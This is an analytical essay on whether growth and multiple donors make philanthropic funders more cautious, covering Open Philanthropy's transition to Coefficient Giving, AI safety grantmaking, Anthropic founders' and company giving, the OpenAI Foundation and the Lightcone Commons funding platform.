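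Scanlon had often called the foundation a risk taker, but he began to doubt the term while writing the memo. Giving $2,000 to *Sesame Street* in its early days, so that poor children could have television sets, was not much of a gamble. He settled on "philanthropic opportunists" instead. The foundation's main loss in 2007 was its openness to strangers. Its remaining subjects, which included reducing imprisonment and advancing workers' rights, were hardly safe, and a specialist may take chances in a field that a generalist would not. But a foundation closed to strangers can miss good ideas. Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation whom Scanlon quotes, said that half of the results she was proudest of at Ford came from ideas that outsiders had brought in.

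Scanlon attributes the change to the fashion for strategic philanthropy and does not say that the foundation had grown. The case therefore shows that an open funder can become closed, but not that growth causes this.

### How growth could make a funder cautious

A funder with more money to give needs more people to give it. A staff of three can settle an unusual case by talking it over, but a staff of 150 can't, so it writes rules to treat similar applicants alike. Rules written for ordinary cases tend to exclude unusual ones. If the money comes from more donors, the funder also has to keep all of them content. A bigger funder has more to lose from a scandal, too.

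In the earlier example, a funder with 100 grants considered an unusual project worth two units of good. A 10% chance of a scandal that would make the other grants 10% less effective cut the project's value to about one unit. If the funder grows to 1,000 grants and nothing else changes, the expected damage rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 999, or about ten units, and the project's net value falls to about minus eight. The funder should now turn it down, even though its attitude to risk has not changed.

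This holds only if the scandal harms every other grant by the same percentage, however many there are. If one embarrassing grant among 1,000 made the others only 1% less effective, the project would still be worth about one unit. Open Philanthropy's experience with Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that became a conference venue, suggests that the harm can spread widely. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, Alexander Berger wrote that he had not objected to the grant because he saw no major risk to the institution. He later regretted this because critics mocked the building as a castle, which hurt many people who had nothing to do with the grant.

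Growth can also make a funder bolder. A failed $1 million grant uses 10% of a $10 million budget but only 0.1% of a $1 billion budget. A larger staff can include specialists who recognise good unusual projects, and a larger budget can fund many long shots.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy more than doubled its staff in the two years to 2023, and it has kept growing since.

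| Year | Staff | Money directed to grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 110 | Over $750 million |
| 2024 | From just over 100 to nearly 150 | About $670 million |
| 2025 | Nearly 150 at the start | Over $1 billion |
| 2026 | About 70 new hires planned | On track for $2 billion |

The 2024 total is an estimate, based on donors other than Good Ventures giving at least $100 million, about 15% of the total. The other totals come from Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and Semafor.

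In the letter, Berger expects growth and additional donors to bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion and caution". He wants to keep making bets that seem weird, and he plans to give staff lower in the organisation more autonomy and to shorten the approval process for lower-risk grants. Whether faster approval helps depends on what "lower-risk" means. If it means unlikely to cause harm or embarrassment, officers will be able to quickly fund projects that will probably fail. If it means likely to succeed, busy officers will make more safe grants because they will be quicker to approve than bold ones.

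So far, a shortage of staff seems to have held back AI safety grants more than excessive rules have. When readers asked in 2024 why Open Philanthropy spent so little on AI safety, one of its employees blamed a lack of staff. Open Philanthropy later admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety research that year. It attributed this to difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. In 2025 it changed the approval process for one large call for proposals, and its technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. If growth simply made funders more cautious, we would expect the opposite, though a funder can spend faster without taking more risk.

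The number of people who choose grants has not kept up with the money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be about $17 million to $33 million each. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants averaged a little under $800,000 in 2025. At that size, each person would have to make about 20 to 40 grants a year.

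Small first grants would be even harder to fit in. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. If grantmakers made only grants of that size, each would have to make 67 to 133 a year to spend the money. Berger acknowledges that creating new grantees takes far more labour per dollar at first than expanding existing ones, but he writes that it can produce better results later. He expects different teams to make different choices, and would accept slower growth in AI grants in 2026 for the sake of growth afterwards.

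### Two accounts of hits-based giving

Karnofsky's 2016 essay explained how Open Philanthropy thought about risk. Coefficient Giving has replaced it with a shorter page that draws on the essay but differs in several places.

| Subject | 2016 essay | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| How often grants fail | Much of the best philanthropy probably fails | Some grants have no impact, and many do about as well as expected |
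| Effect of comparing expected values | Will often favour risky projects | Can favour safer ones in practice, because estimates tend to be optimistic |
| Evidence | No strong evidence needed | No strong evidence needed, but clear goals and legible outputs |
| Agreement among staff | As few decision-makers as possible | No consensus needed, and fast discretionary grants for experienced staff |
| Controversy | Not worth great effort to avoid | No such passage, though "weird" ideas are welcome |
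| Conflicts of interest | Disclose them, but do not rule out friends' projects | No such passage |
| Looking overconfident | Accept the appearance, and some real risk of it | Forecast results and track them, to avoid overconfidence |

Coefficient Giving rejects consensus as firmly as ever. It says that if committees of seasoned professionals launched every start-up, there would be many solid businesses but few breakthroughs. It also mentions a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days.

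The most important addition is the demand for legible outputs. Coefficient Giving says it does not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. This rule need not exclude long shots, since a vaccine project with a 10% chance of success has a clear goal. But it would be hard to justify a grant like James Martin's gift to Oxford, which paid a few unusual people to think about large questions. Officers could also satisfy the rule with easy promises of papers and conferences.

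In the most personal part of the 2016 essay, on conflicts of interest, Karnofsky wrote that he shared a house with people who were also interested in effective giving. If he had barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most. He promised to disclose such ties and look for opposing views, but he would still back a project that attracted his friends and few other people. A co-founder can write this under his own name more easily than an organisation can when it is asking strangers to trust it with their money.

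The historical examples changed too. Both texts cite the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, but the essay's third example is the conservative legal movement and the later page's is the polio vaccine, which hardly anyone regrets. The later page lists protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare as recent successes. It omits AI safety, which Berger's letter describes as one of the organisation's biggest wins.

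None of this proves that the grants became safer. Karnofsky was writing for people who had followed GiveWell and expected strong evidence, so he had to explain at length why he would do without it. The later page is an introduction for people who may know nothing about either organisation, and an editor might have cut the awkward passages to save space. Coefficient Giving had also gained ten years of experience, and staff who have seen many optimistic estimates prove wrong have good reason to trust such estimates less. The later page is more candid in naming some disappointments, including biosecurity advocacy for funding, most of which was never authorised.

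The new wording could still affect grants if staff treat it as policy. A manager can now cite a written requirement for clear goals against a vague but promising proposal, and an officer who wants to fund something controversial no longer has a passage to quote in its defence.

Coefficient Giving could use its own records to check whether it has become more cautious, because its staff forecast the odds of success when they recommend grants. If, for example, the average forecast for new AI safety grants had risen from 20% in 2017 to 60% in 2026, that would be strong evidence of greater caution. The comparison would have to stay within one field, because adding money for proven malaria programmes would raise the overall average even if staff in all other fields took more risks.

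### Several donors instead of one

Coefficient Giving worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name*. It took its new name on 18 November 2025 to mark its work with other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she had always intended the research for any donor with similar principles. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $200 million through the organisation in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. Its programmes are becoming multi-donor funds, and outside donors can choose which ones to join.

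More donors could widen or narrow the range of projects that get funded, depending on how they decide. Suppose five donors would each accept half of the unusual proposals they see, independently of one another. About 3% of proposals would get funded if all five had to agree, and about 97% if one were enough. A project that Good Ventures rejects, such as some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, now has a better chance of finding another funder.

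Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024 to fight lead poisoning. Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others put in $104 million, which program officers can decide quickly how to spend. The donors exercise their caution earlier, when they choose whether to join. It is easier to find several rich donors who want to protect children from lead than several who want to study whether computers can suffer.

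The early figures are consistent with this worry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that by November 2025 outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice, mostly to global health. Coefficient Giving accepts that its partners may divide their money among the funds differently than its staff would.

Even so, conventional donors could indirectly pay for strange projects. If an outside donor gave $40 million to global health, Good Ventures could move $40 million of its own from health to AI safety. But the outside donor might feel cheated, because they meant to add to the health budget, not replace part of it. Open Philanthropy said that treating donors' money as interchangeable would do them a disservice, and admitted that it had no clear principles yet for handling the problem.

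Other donors also give the organisation a new reason to protect its reputation. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. The team will find out when a grant upsets a donor, but won't hear from applicants whose odd proposals nobody wrote up. Berger told Semafor that "being weird is a cost", though he also considers it a natural and healthy role for philanthropy.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and company fund

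The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in New York on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives its valuation as $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, or more than nine times the assets of Good Ventures.

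The founders are living donors who can each choose their own grants or hire someone to do it. About half of employees also take part in donation matching, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, and early employees could get three dollars for every dollar they gave. Several hundred independent donors would greatly help unusual projects, since an applicant would need to convince only one of them. But these donors work in the same offices and hear the same arguments, and many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). They may therefore all like the same unusual projects and overlook others.

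After a popular technology podcast, AI workers donated $40 million to help chickens, pigs and other animals in industrial agriculture (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). The collection is an early sign of what these donors will fund. Few established foundations would have given so much to this cause so quickly. The cause was unfashionable, but campaigns for farm animals already had ten years of results, so the donors risked their reputations more than their money.

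That risk is real for Anthropic's people. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog comment in which Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, explained his own charitable donations and compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant to die. Donors who discuss their reasoning publicly can still have to defend it sixteen years later, which may lead other donors to keep theirs private.

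Anthropic controls its 5% fund, a wholly owned LLC, so a scandal would involve its customers and shareholders as well as its founders. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, although the freedom to fund political work is one of the main advantages of an LLC and part of the reason Open Philanthropy became one. Anthropic mentions the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the money and says that "bolder approaches may be needed". It announced the fund only in October 2026, and its grants don't yet show how bold it will be.

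Stan points out a different danger, that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If a serious accident made investors sell AI shares, funding for research on accidents could fall just when it was most useful. Unlike the FTX Future Fund's donors, holders of listed shares can sell some and put the proceeds in an endowment. These shareholders might still hesitate to fund a group that wants to stop their company from training its next model.

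### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion. The foundation has no living donor who can approve a strange grant alone, so its board and staff make the decisions. In theory it is unusually free to take risks, because it raises no money from the public and the company can't punish it for a grant.

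The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI. Suppose the foundation gives $1 million to researchers who find a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, and the news lowers the company's value by 0.1%. The foundation's stake would lose $130 million. A board that cared only about its mission might still think the research worth funding, particularly as it is also responsible for the company. But few foundations have such a direct financial reason to avoid grants that might succeed.

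The foundation's subjects so far include using AI to prevent and treat disease, and "AI resilience". Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving has also funded a lot of work on AI resilience. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead the disease work. His former colleagues compare notes with the foundation, so it may learn their tolerance for failure and also repeat their mistakes. The disease work is easy to explain and appeals to almost everyone. A large budget could fund plenty of disease research that will probably fail, but the choice of subject does not show whether the foundation will pay for work that embarrasses OpenAI.

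### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, started Lightcone Commons, a funding platform meant to keep any single cautious donor from determining what gets money. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow or picks projects directly. When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $75,000 of a $100,000 grant and the second pays $25,000.

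No funder can block another's grant. An evaluator can recommend any organisation, whether or not it applied. Applications do not need a Speculation Grant first, unlike most at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka keeps some control because he selects the evaluators that funders do not bring themselves.

The platform is partly a response to Lightcone's troubles with Good Ventures. Its website criticizes funders for often policing their grantees' associations and reputations for good publicity. Tallinn and Moskovitz were nevertheless both expected to be large funders in the first round. A donor in Moskovitz's position can see where his money would go before committing any, and exclude grants he does not want to answer for, which other donors can still fund. Each donor's reputational risk then comes mainly from the grants they chose, although newspapers may not distinguish between one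 donor's grants and another's.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. He was one of the round's evaluators and had taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times. Lightcone Commons had made its funding decisions for the round by November 2026, but one round can't show whether the platform will stay open to unusual projects as it grows. Funders can leave whenever they like, so a nervous newcomer can easily try the platform, but grantees with long projects have little security.

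Growth would also change the evaluators' incentives. They receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator earns $20,000 on $1 million and $400,000 on $20 million. An evaluator with a large following would have a good income to protect, and might start leaving out the recommendations most likely to scare funders away.
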